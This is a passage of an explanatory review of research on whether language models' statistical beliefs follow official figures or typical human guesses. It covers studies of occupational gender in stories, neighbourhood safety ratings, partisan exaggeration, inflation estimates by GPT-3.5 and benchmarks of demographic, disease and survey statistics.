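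The models also put far more women in their stories than official figures or people's ratings would predict. The median job was 47% male in the official figures and 57% in people's ratings, but less than 20% in every model's stories. Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training is the cause, because men were the main characters in 82% of stories by GPT-2 XL, an older model without it. However, GPT-2 XL differs from the newer models in many other ways.

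Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested this more directly by following one seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, through its training. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after training on sample answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after training on tasks that a program can check. If half of the base model's characters in a job were women, about 76% would be women after the final stage.

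The base model's stereotypes about which jobs are more male or female persisted after post-training. In the regression described earlier, the effect of post-training would appear mainly as a change in the constant a, with little change in how closely the answers follow T or H. Post-training can't be the only cause of the surplus of women, because the base model already overrepresented women relative to the official figures in nearly all of the 84 jobs checked. The sample answers used in training don't explain the increase, since they contained only 7.7% more female words than male words.

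### Asking the question directly

An experiment led by World Bank researchers illustrates the difference between choosing a story character's gender and estimating the share of workers who are men or women. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 12 jobs and 10 household tasks. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from almost always men to almost always women. The researchers then put the same question to eight models. The scale is cruder than a percentage, but the question is about the population.

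Across the five general-purpose models, the correlation with people's answers averaged 0.81. When the researchers asked for a film, podcast or other piece of media about someone doing the same work, the correlation fell by about 0.23 across all eight models, and most models shifted toward men. For cooks, the general-purpose models' direct answers corresponded to about 16% men, but men made up 79% of the characters. The shift was largest in Hindi and Yoruba. Asking the models to match the country's actual demographics did not reliably improve the results.

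The stories in Chen and colleagues' experiment had too many women, while these had too many men. If both results measured beliefs, the models would need to hold contradictory beliefs about the workforce. More likely, the models follow different conventions for different kinds of writing. Men also outnumber women in film and television, where they make up roughly 75% of characters.

The models' direct answers don't settle whether they follow the truth or typical human answers. The 30 American respondents' answers had a correlation of 0.95 with official employment figures, so the two differ on few questions. In India the correlation was only 0.42, but the official figures there undercount women in informal work, which makes them a doubtful measure of the truth.

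Models' knowledge of official figures also varies by topic. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) tested models on factual questions about demographic statistics. GPT-4o scored about 90 on gender but only 54.6 on race, which was still the best race score. Two open models, WizardLM-2 and Llama 3.2, had the highest gender scores.

### Neighbourhood names

A neighbourhood's reputation can differ from its recorded crime, so safety ratings are a useful test of whether models rely on stereotypes. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven models to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). Each prompt gave the neighbourhood's name, its coordinates or both. Most models gave almost the same rating everywhere when they had only coordinates. When given names, their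 ratings varied more and were generally lower where violent crime was higher.

To separate crime from demographics, the researchers matched 28 pairs of Los Angeles neighbourhoods with similar rates of violent crime. In each pair, one neighbourhood was at least 50% Hispanic and the other at most 25%. All seven models rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods as less safe on average. The researchers couldn't test this clearly in Chicago, where the share of Black residents correlates so strongly with violent crime (0.75) that only eight suitable pairs existed.

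The table shows the results for Los Angeles. Recognition (d′) measures how well a model distinguishes real neighbourhood names from invented ones such as "Ferncroft Heights". It is zero if the model can't tell them apart. The last column shows how much the rating changes when the Hispanic share rises by one standard deviation while crime and income stay the same.

| Model | Recognition (d′) | Correlation of safety rating with violent crime | Gap in matched pairs (points) | Change per standard deviation of Hispanic share (points) |
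|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.15 | −0.40 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.27 | −0.58 | −0.76 | −0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.17 | −0.38 | −1.24 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 3.56 | −0.70 | −2.30 | −0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.85 | −0.57 | −1.19 | −0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 4.82 | −0.73 | −1.87 | −0.49 |

Models that were better at recognising real neighbourhoods tended to follow crime more closely and also to apply more demographic stereotype. Both can rise together because a model can associate a neighbourhood's name with its crime and with a stereotype of its residents. Suppose a neighbourhood's reputation in the training text is 70% crime and 30% stereotype, with the two unrelated. A model that barely recognises the names gives ratings that are mostly noise, while one that knows them well reproduces both parts of the reputation. If the influence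 of reputation grows from half the size of the noise to three times its size, the correlation between ratings and crime strengthens from −0.33 to −0.84. The amount by which the stereotype lowers ratings also grows sixfold, although the mixture is still 70 to 30.

The evidence for a trend is only suggestive because it comes from seven models. The correlation between recognition and the demographic effect of the name was −0.75 in Los Angeles (p = 0.066). The last column also complicates the pattern, because GPT-4o followed crime much more closely than Qwen2.5-14B but had a somewhat smaller penalty after the researchers adjusted for income. The matched pairs don't adjust for income. Greater knowledge may therefore improve the mixture in some models.

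Even when Nguyen and Lin gave GPT-4o-mini the correct crime rank of each neighbourhood within its city, a neighbourhood's name still lowered the model's ratings more in neighbourhoods with larger Hispanic or Black populations. When they placed neighbourhoods in the wrong city, as in "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", the model's ratings barely changed.

The study didn't ask people to rate the same neighbourhoods, so there is no H from which to calculate a truth weight. Earlier research it cites found that people in Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore perceived more crime where more young Black men lived, even after accounting for measured crime. The models err in the same direction as those people, but their error could be smaller or larger.

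### When models exaggerate more than people

A model could also overshoot, starting from a real difference between groups and exaggerating it more than people do. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, had all three numbers needed to test this. They used an American election survey in which Democrats and Republicans placed themselves on scales for issues such as health insurance, and respondents also placed the two parties. Six models then placed the parties on the same scales. The researchers measured exaggeration with a number γ:

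guess for one party = its members' average + γ × (its members' average − the other party's average)

An accurate guess has γ = 0. The average γ was 0.44 for people, 0.59 for Llama 3 8B, 0.76 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.86 for Llama 2 70B, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. If Republicans average 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3.5, people would place Republicans at about 4.9 and GPT-4 would place them at 5.4. GPT-4's answer has a truth weight of about −1, because it is as far beyond the human guess as the human guess is from the truth.

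Larger models did not appear to exaggerate less, since the smallest model had the lowest average. However, the values varied a lot between questions, and the wording may have inflated all of them, because the survey asked where the party stands, and a party's platform can be more extreme than its supporters' views. People answered the same question, so the wording affects the comparison with T more than the comparison between models and people.

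A chatbot can exaggerate a group's views and still describe them more accurately than people do. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), chatbots playing a Democrat and a Republican expressed more extreme environmental attitudes than real members of those parties. But the Republican chatbot's answers were much closer to Republicans' actual attitudes than Democrats' guesses were.

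Other models' errors may not reflect any real difference between groups. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how people and models interpreted unfamiliar, arbitrary material. Thinking about what others believe led people to exaggerate real group differences, but led models to produce stereotypes unrelated to people's actual responses.

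*When Synthetic Users Fail* measured how much language models exaggerate differences between groups when they simulate survey respondents. The researchers gave four models the demographic details of real people and asked how each person would answer. They calculated the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains, which is 0% if groups don't differ and 100% if everyone in a group answers alike. For Americans, political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's own answers about gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models.

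These are extreme examples. The table shows the median excess (the share explained in the model's answers minus the share explained in people's answers) when models gave one answer for each person.

| Model | American attitudes (percentage points) | Values in 63 countries (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (more capable) | 8.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2.6 | 3.0 |
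| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 5.1 | 13.6 |

In both families, the more capable model had the larger excess. As with neighbourhoods, noise may be part of the reason, because random answers from a weaker model add variation that group membership can't explain.

Group membership can explain a large share of the variation in a model's answers even when the model gets the difference between groups right. Suppose two equally large groups of people have average answers half a point apart, with a standard deviation of 0.75 within each group. Group membership then explains 10% of the variation. If a model gets both averages exactly right but makes the members of each group too alike, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, the share rises to 61%.

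The models in the benchmark also exaggerated the differences between groups. The median gap between groups in Sonnet's answers was 2.3 times the real gap for American attitudes and 2.5 times for the international values. On whether government should provide for everyone, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while the simulated people differed by 74. A model that always gives the likeliest answer could produce some of this exaggeration without any mistaken belief, as with the pronouns. But the models still overstated how much group membership explains when they gave a probability for every answer. The benchmark has no human guesses about these groups, so it can't show that models exaggerate more than people would.

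Models can also exaggerate without a stereotype to copy. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) described two invented animal communities to 100 people and nine models. The larger community had 18 good and 8 bad actions, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so both had the same proportion of good actions. When asked to choose a teammate, people picked one from the smaller community 46% of the time, while the models did so 15% of the time on average.

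The results show no clear trend with model size. GPT-4o chose the smaller community 5% of the time, GPT-5.2 12%, Gemma 2 9B 11%, and Qwen2.5-14B 32%. When both communities had the same number of descriptions, the four models retested chose the smaller one between 37% and 52% of the time, so the amount of information about each community explains much of the preference for the larger one.

Preferring the larger community can be reasonable. Someone who initially expects an even mix of good and bad actions should update more after 26 descriptions than after 13, and so rate the larger community slightly higher. A model that did this and always chose the option it rated higher would never choose the smaller community. To test for a real error, Mai and colleagues made the larger community slightly worse, with 16 good and 8 bad actions. Four models still chose the smaller, better one only 22% to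 35% of the time. This result isn't conclusive either, because someone who expected an even mix strongly enough would still rate the larger community higher.

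## Beliefs about prices and population figures

Models' inflation estimates can be compared with both the truth and public opinion, because statisticians publish an official rate and surveys regularly ask people what they think it is. In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, a Bank of England working paper, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) made this comparison for Britain and found that the average answer of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, was closer to the official rate than to households' estimates. Studies of other official statistics include more models, and larger models tend to be more accurate. But hardly any of this evidence comes from models that differ only in size.

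### Inflation after the training cutoff

The Bank of England's quarterly Inflation Attitudes Survey asks a representative sample of people how much prices have changed over the past 12 months and will change in future. Anesti and colleagues mainly used the survey from February 2023, which had 4,472 participants. They took the true value from an official measure of consumer prices that includes homeowners' housing costs.

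GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021, just before British inflation surged. The official rate had averaged 2.6% since 1989, but by February 2023 it was 9.2%. The model couldn't have copied that figure, or what households said about it, from its training text.

The researchers described each survey respondent to the model, including age, income and housing, and told it to pretend to be that person. They also listed recent price rises of 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafés, 88% for energy and 5% for everything else. The model then chose one of the survey's answer options, listed in shuffled order.

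| Average answer (%) | Official rate | Households | GPT-3.5, temperature 0 | GPT-3.5, temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation in February 2023 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| The same question without price figures | | | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Inflation one year later | 3.8 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

Without the price figures, the model's answers stayed close to the historical average. With them, its average answer was closer to the official rate than to the households' average answer at both temperatures, and it was 0.2 points from the official rate at the higher temperature.

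This is weak evidence that the model tracks the truth, because the typical household answer was only 0.6 points from the true value. Such a small gap makes the truth weight very unstable. It is 1.3 at the higher temperature and 3.5 at the lower one.

The average also depends on the temperature, which the researchers set to 1.5 because that value best matched households' answers in an earlier survey, from November 2022. Raising the temperature lowered the model's average toward the official rate, partly by making some of the simulated people report that prices had fallen, even though every price in the prompt had risen.

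The model overestimated the following year's inflation by about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for households. Its answers for inflation five years ahead stayed above 5%, while households expected about 4%.

### A nearly correct total from the wrong parts

An answer can also be close to the official rate because mistakes cancel out. Overall inflation is roughly the average of the price rises for different goods, weighted by their share of household spending. For the figures in the prompt, that average is 9.9%. GPT-3.5 answered 10.8%, and Anesti and colleagues calculated Shapley values to find out how it reached that answer. The Shapley value of a price rise is how much the answer changes when that rise replaces a zero in the prompt, averaged over every order in which the price rises could be added.

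| Component | Share of spending (%) | Correct contribution (points) | Contribution to GPT-3.5's answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 17 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Energy | 4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Everything else | 79 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Total | 100 | 9.9 | 10.7 |

The components in the last column add up to 10.7, but the paper prints a total one point higher. The model gave food more than twice its proper influence, which raised its answer by 3.8 points. It gave energy and everything else too little, which lowered the answer by 2.9 points, so most of the error cancelled out.

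When the researchers varied one price rise at a time, a one-point increase in food inflation raised the model's answer by 0.68 points. The answer should have risen by 0.17 points, in line with food's share of spending. In the survey's data from 2011 to 2021, a one-point increase in food inflation went with a rise of 0.32 points in households' average estimate. People also overreact to food prices, but apparently less than the model did, if these figures are comparable.

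The comparison with people is rough, because the human figure comes from changes over time, when other things were also changing. The model may also have given too much weight to every figure it received, which is a simpler explanation than imitation. The prompt listed food first and didn't include shares of spending, so such a model would overreact to food prices even if it had learned nothing about shoppers. The model's reaction to energy prices was about 3.5 times too strong, which fits this explanation.

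Other results suggest that GPT-3.5 had no consistent method. Its answer barely changed as inflation in "everything else" rose from zero to 2%, but above 2% it rose at almost exactly the right rate. When food inflation was already very high, a further increase could lower its answer. Within the ranges where it responded steadily, its answer would have gone up by about 1.6 percentage points if all prices had risen by one more point.

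### Differences between households

Inflation differs between households because they buy different things. Some of these differences are much larger than the 0.6-point gap in the overall averages, and they can be compared across the official statistics, the survey and the model. The table shows one group's inflation minus another's in February 2023, in percentage points. The model's temperature was zero.

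| Groups compared | Official figures | Households' estimates | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners with a mortgage and council tenants | −1.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Outright owners and council tenants | −1.4 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Incomes above £45,000 and below £10,000 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Ages 55–64 and 16–24 | −0.6 | 5.0 | −0.4 |
| South East England and Scotland | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The housing results are the study's best evidence that the model's answers can depart from typical human answers toward the truth. Owners with a mortgage and council tenants gave similar estimates, although their actual inflation rates differed by 1.5 points. The model's answers for the two groups differed by nearly that much, which gives a truth weight of about 0.8. A model that gave the same answer for both groups would have a truth weight slightly below zero.

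The truth weight for age is even better, at 0.97, but it is weaker evidence that the model tracks the truth. Older respondents reported much higher inflation than the youngest ones, and the model's answers didn't reproduce this gap. But the true difference between age groups is so small that a model that treated all ages alike would get 0.90. For regions, the model's error was larger than the households' and in the same direction.

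These comparisons are approximate because the official differences are unadjusted gaps between groups, while the other two columns adjust for respondents' other characteristics. The model also matched individuals poorly, with a correlation of only 0.03 between real respondents' answers and those of their simulated counterparts.

The results are even harder to interpret because the model was told in the prompt to play a survey respondent. A model playing that role should have given the households' estimates, so an answer closer to the official figures would be an error.

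### Later and smaller models

Anesti and colleagues asked later OpenAI models the same question without any price figures. The average answer rose by about 3 percentage points for each year later a model was released. Some of the later models had the same official cutoff of September 2021, and the researchers suspect that post-training with human feedback had passed on information about the surge.

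Higher inflation estimates from newer models do not necessarily show progress. The question covered "the last 12 months" without giving a date, so an answer of 9% would have been almost exactly right for February 2023 but wrong a year later, when inflation had fallen to 3.8%. A newer model that gave this answer may be repeating what people wrote during the surge in inflation.

The researchers also tried six open models with up to 30 billion parameters whose training data ended early enough. The smaller ones often failed to answer. One listed several options, and another replied that "risen by 13-14%" was probably a typo. These failures were least common in the largest instruction-tuned model, but it still did clearly worse than GPT-3.5. Size therefore helped models give a usable answer, but the results don't show whether it improved their beliefs about inflation.

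GPT-3.5 turned new price figures into a plausible inflation rate that it can't have copied. But the prompt supplied those figures, so the experiment mostly tests how the model uses information it is given, as did the earlier experiments with base rates and random series. Results from one 2023 model also can't show whether answers change with model size. Current models are far more capable and might calculate the weighted average correctly.

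### Ten surveys of the United States

The benchmark by Plečko and colleagues, described earlier, tests what models have learned about populations without giving them the figures. The researchers used ten American datasets to make 75 tasks that each concern one characteristic, such as diabetes by age group, and 94 that each combine two to five, such as diabetes by age, sex and income. They concluded that language models have learned little about how such characteristics are distributed in the real world.

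The score for each task depends on the average distance between the model's probabilities and the survey's:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / crude guess's distance)

Negative scores count as zero. For a yes-or-no question, the benchmark's crude guess is either 50% for every group or the more common overall answer for everyone (0% or 100%), whichever is closer to the truth.

For example, Plečko and colleagues asked models both whether a 16-year-old had ever used marijuana and how probable that was. For the second question, the model chose from 22 options ranging from 0% to 100%. The table gives the best models' average scores.

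| Tasks | Question about a person | Question about a share |
|---|---|---|
| One characteristic | 22 | 41 |
| Two to five characteristics | 17 | 33 |

Asking for the share of a group, rather than about one person, nearly doubled the best score. The question about a person calls for a single answer, and if most 16-year-olds have never used marijuana, the best answer is "no". Suppose a model knows the exact share in every group but always gives the more likely answer. If that answer is "no" for every group, the model scores zero because its answers are identical to the crude guess.

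A model with perfect knowledge of the shares could therefore still score low on this kind of question. The same problem affected the pronoun experiments. Researchers should measure a model's statistical beliefs by asking it for the statistics.

On the tasks with two to five characteristics, the tuned version in every model family matched the true proportions at least as well on average as the base version. These results give no sign that post-training, by making models give a single answer, hides accurate proportions that a base model learned.

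### How strict is the score?

Even when the question asks for a share, a score of 41 doesn't mean that 41% of the model's answers are right. The same error can produce very different scores, depending on the true share. The table applies the formula to a single group and a model that is always 5 percentage points off, and ignores the small allowance for sampling error.

| True share (%) | Error of the better crude guess (points) | Score for a 5-point error |
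|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 25 | 25 | 80 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 48 | 2 | 0 |

If the true share is 48%, a model that answers 43% gets the same score as one that answers 90%. The answer options can also lower the score of a model that picks the right one. If the true share is 1%, the right option is "0%–5%", which the benchmark converts to 2.5%. That is 1.5 points off, while the crude guess of 0% is 1 point off, so the model scores zero.

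A model that shifts its estimates toward the middle of the range, as people do when they estimate proportions, would do especially badly on rare behaviours. It could rank the groups correctly and still score zero. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned nothing about a population.

Plečko and colleagues also calculated the score for a method that ignores differences between groups and gives every group the true average of the whole population. On the 63 tasks they used to test two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, this method scored 46, higher than either model. Someone who asked one of these models for the risk of diabetes at their age, sex and income would often have got a better estimate from the national average.

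The researchers take this as confirmation that models lack robust knowledge of populations. However, the comparison gives the method the exact national average, which is itself a statistic that a model would have to learn. The models may have had the average slightly wrong or exaggerated the differences between groups, and the score combines both kinds of error.

### Which statistics do models know?

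Models did best on the census data, FBI arrest statistics, and official figures on degrees and occupations. For three of these four datasets, the exact tables behind the questions are on government websites, which fits the explanation that models repeat published answers. The scoring may also partly explain the good results. Many occupations are dominated by one sex or race, so a guess that all groups are equally common is easy to beat.

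To check for memorisation, the researchers looked at whether the models did better on questions they answered with more confidence. The models didn't, which suggests that they had not memorised the benchmark's questions. But a model could have learned the answers from a government table without seeing the questions, and the check wouldn't reveal this.

Web access didn't help GPT-4.1 on the hardest tasks. The researchers let it search for answers to 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again. Eight of the 11 concerned marijuana use in groups defined by combinations such as education and race. A search may not find any table with the exact figures, in which case the model would have had to calculate them from the raw survey data.

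Scores were lower on tasks with several characteristics than on tasks with one, but not only because narrower groups are harder. The two sets of tasks also cover different questions and use different datasets. Among the tasks with two to five characteristics, scores didn't clearly fall as the number rose.

### Learning a share from individual cases

A model might also learn a share by reading about many individuals, without ever seeing the statistic. To test this, Plečko and colleagues had a model write 2,500 short stories about people drawn from the drug-use survey. Each story mentioned whether the person smoked, drank or had ever used certain drugs. No story stated a share, but together they reflected the true proportions in the population.

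The researchers trained two small models on the stories, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. The models' answers to questions about a person hardly improved, although these should have improved most if the models had learned to match the frequencies in the text. When asked for a share, Llama improved on 6 of the 10 tasks with one characteristic, and Mistral on 3. Both models scored zero on all 33 tasks with several characteristics, before and after the training.

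A similar experiment with health data had mixed results. Llama's stated shares improved on four of ten simple tasks, while Mistral's improved on one and got worse on three.

These results don't rule out learning from individual cases, because only a few of the 2,500 stories describe any given narrow group, such as Hispanic women in their thirties without a degree, and pre-training involves far more text. But the results suggest that models don't easily learn the frequency matching described earlier from a modest number of examples.

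### What the benchmark implies about size

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored higher than the open models on the 63 tasks that all of them answered. Plečko and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may have done better because it was the largest model they tested. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.1's size, and the model also differs from the open models in its data and post-training. Llama 3 is the only family they tested at two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, which isn't enough to establish a trend. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

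The results also can't show whether the better models are more accurate than the public, because the benchmark compares models only with official data and has no human guesses. A model that gave typical human answers would score low on questions that people get wrong, as would a model that answered at random.

### Disease rates and how often people write about them

For diseases, researchers have tested whether models' answers track the true rates or how often a disease and a group of people appear together in text. Newspapers may write about a disease in one group far more than that group's share of cases would justify. A model that learned from those mentions would have a mistaken belief about who gets the disease, even if no writer had stated a false rate.

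Cross-Care, a 2024 benchmark, ranked demographic groups for each disease in three ways: by the model's probabilities, by real rates in the United States, and by how often the group and the disease appear together in a large collection of training text. The models' rankings differed substantially from the real ones. The benchmark uses the probability a model assigns to a sentence linking a group to a disease, which is more like asking about a person than asking about a share. A mismatch may therefore reflect which sentences people write, as well as what the model would answer if asked for the rate.

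*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) similarly compared associations in online text, GPT-4's output and actual disease rates in the United States. The study notes that developers rarely disclose their training data, so researchers have to count mentions in other text and assume that the model's data were similar.

Real rates and mentions also tend to rise together, because common diseases usually get more attention. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which tested how well models diagnose rare diseases, the less rare diseases were also the famous ones, and the models diagnosed them more accurately. Comparing only diseases with the same number of published cases in the test collection narrowed the accuracy gap only slightly, from 15.9 to 15.1 percentage points. But the number of cases is only a stand-in for how often each disease appeared in training, so the study doesn't claim to have separated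 the effects of real rates and mentions.

When the truth and the typical human answer are highly correlated, it is hard to tell which one a model's answers track. Diseases help separate the two when people write about them far more, or far less, than their frequency would suggest.

### Countries that appear less often in text

*WorldBench*, published in 2024, suggests that models report official statistics more accurately for some countries than for others. It tested 20 models on 11 World Bank statistics about individual countries, including population and carbon emissions. Error rates were 1.5 times higher for countries in sub-Saharan Africa than for those in North America. The difference was consistent across models and statistics.

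The World Bank publishes the figures for both regions in the same tables, so availability alone doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that other writers repeat North American figures more often, which fits the expectation that accuracy rises soonest on facts that appear many times in the training text. The difference doesn't show whether models track the published figures or typical human answers, because the public may also know less about countries that get less coverage.

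### Questions that the public gets wrong

Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that promotes public knowledge of global statistics, has collected many questions on which typical human answers differ from the truth. In 2017, it commissioned polls in 14 countries with 13 questions about subjects such as global development. It later left out the question on climate forecasts because people already knew the answer.

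Gapminder has since tested chatbots on a larger set of questions. Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling, in *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, describe a test of 365 questions, each with one correct, one wrong and one very wrong answer. They asked every question in up to 108 versions, at a temperature close to zero, and had three other models grade the replies. Observable's interactive chart of the results, *aiwb svg* (2024), shows the share of correct answers for both people and models, and describes the questions as ones that people generally get wrong.

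With three options, guessing would be right a third of the time. If fewer than a third of people choose the correct answer, at least one wrong answer must be more popular, and a model that gave the most common human answer would get the question wrong. The most common human answer should therefore differ from the correct one on many of these questions.

*Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a teaching guide from the school WAB, reports that the models far outperformed humans in early 2025, though they still had some misconceptions. In *Analysis of Different LLMs (Large Language Models)*, a student analysis of the data by moyartumanley, every model was right at least about half the time, and OpenAI's o3 did best. Both sources are informal summaries, but such scores would be very hard to explain if the models had only learned to give the most common human answer.

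The results don't show that the models would be right about statistics nobody has published. Most of the correct answers come from well-known international sources, and Gapminder has publicised some of the questions widely. A model could also have learned from Gapminder's writing that the answer most people find surprising is usually correct.

The results also don't show a clear improvement with newer models. According to moyartumanley, some older models did better than newer ones from the same company. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Claude Sonnet 4. The analysis groups models by company and release date instead of size, so it can't show the effect of size alone.

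The wording of the request could also change an answer. Zheng and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro what share of the world's waste comes from North America. When they asked it to put the correct answer on a museum poster, it chose 42%, the very wrong answer. When they asked it to describe in three steps how it reached its answer, it correctly chose 14%. The model had evidently learned enough to answer correctly, but a request for something eye-catching may have made the larger figure more likely. Asking only one version of the question would have given a misleading impression of what the model had learned.

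### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares official figures, the public's guesses and the answers of several sizes of one model family on the same statistics. Gapminder's data come close, but its chart records only how many people were wrong, not how many chose each wrong answer. Researchers can therefore use it to tell whether a model is more accurate than the public, but not whether the model's remaining errors are the same ones the public makes.

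The climate survey described earlier measured both the share of people in each country willing to contribute money and the public's guess about that share. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tested models on the gap between the two, with eight different amounts of background information about each country. Asking models of several sizes for the actual share, without mentioning public perceptions, would show whether their answers move toward the truth or toward the guesses as models get larger. The two results would be easy to tell apart because the public's guesses are often far too low.

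*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) shows how researchers could collect the human guesses themselves. Crowd workers and models estimated how a group of people had answered survey questions, and the actual answers served as the truth. But each question received only four human estimates. If individual guesses have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an average of four has a standard error of 7.5 points, so a question would be informative only if the truth and the typical human answer were very far apart. With 400 estimates per question, the standard error would fall to 0.75 points.

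## Survey questions that have no correct answer

Opinion questions have no true value (T), so if larger models' answers move closer to the typical human answer (H), the models must be learning more about what people think. The evidence suggests that this happens on simple agree-or-disagree questions. But a model's answering habits can look like agreement with people, and post-training often concentrates its answers on one option even when people are divided.

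### Habits that look like opinions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. The US Census Bureau uses this survey to ask people about their sex, education, health insurance and income. A language model has no sex or income, so none of the options is correct for it. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

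The study measured how evenly a model spread its probability across the options using entropy, scaled to be 0 when one option gets all the probability and 1 when every option gets the same share. With the options in the survey's own order, larger models spread their probability more evenly, and the increase in entropy was similar on every question. The evenness of people's answers varies much more between questions. People divide almost equally when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year.

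The models' answers depended so little on the question because of a preference for the option labelled "A". The researchers measured this preference by showing the options in many different orders:

A-bias = (share of answers that are "A") − 1/k

Here k is the number of options, so a model with no preference scores zero. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

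Averaging a model's answers over different orders of the options cancels the preference. After this correction, base models of every size gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question, and the trend with size disappeared. Post-training made the answers less even but didn't consistently bring them closer to the census. It clearly did so only in models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

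The models in these studies, released between 2019 and 2024, may still have learned something about Americans. The researchers asked each question as if the model were a respondent, and a model can have learned what share of a population gives each answer without reproducing those shares when it answers as a respondent. The layout, with lettered options followed by "Answer:", also resembles an exam. A base model predicting an exam's answer key has little basis for favoring one letter when the question doesn't say who is answering.

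### How a habit imitates agreement with a group

Suppose 55% of group X and 85% of group Y support a policy. A model has no information about the policy but picks "A" 90% of the time.

| Order of the options | Model's apparent support (%) | Distance from group X (points) | Distance from group Y (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Support" is option A | 90 | 35 | 5 |
| "Support" is option B | 10 | 45 | 75 |
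| Average of both orders | 50 | 5 | 35 |

With the answer options in the first order, the model seems to share the views of group Y. Averaging over both orders removes the letter preference, but the model then seems to agree with group X. This is because the averaged answers are evenly split, and an even split is always closest to the group whose members are most divided, whatever they think.

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models' opinions were closest to those of Americans who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic, and that the models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the surveys used, the first groups' answers were spread most evenly across the options compared with other groups in the same demographic category, while the answers of widowed people and those over 65 were spread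 least evenly. The models' apparent agreement with a group could therefore come only from how divided the group was, and not from who wrote the training text.

The same habits can look like an effect of model size, because a larger model that divides its answers evenly will on average be closer to people's answers than a small one that nearly always picks "A".

More recent tests find that the order of options affects the best models much less. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found strong effects in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, much weaker effects in models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and almost none in models that reasoned before answering. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of law school admission questions changed 0.5% to 6.2% of leading models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers. The small models'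 accuracy didn't fall, so most of those changes were probably random.

Law school questions, however, have correct answers, and a model that can work out the answer doesn't have to choose an option by its position. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested choices between policies that have no correct answer. In scenarios about escalation, a Claude model chose the first of five options 22.1% of the time, where 20% would indicate no preference. The effect is small but clear, given 29,580 answers. For comparison, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scales of survey questions moved a 3.5-billion-parameter model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale.

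### Agreement about common sense

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, measured models' agreement with people without using lettered answer options. They used 4,407 statements from news, political emails, books of aphorisms and other sources, and asked whether the respondent agreed with each statement and whether most other people would. An American sample of 2,046 people rated 50 statements each, giving about 23 ratings per statement. The researchers also put both questions to 35 models in separate conversations.

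Each model received three scores. The consensus score is the share of statements on which the model's own answer matches the human majority. The awareness score is the share on which it correctly predicts the majority's answer. The combined score is the square root of consensus times awareness, so a model needs high scores on both to do well.

The models' combined scores averaged 71.9%. Mixtral-8x22B scored highest, at 82.3%, which placed it above 64.5% of the people. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person.

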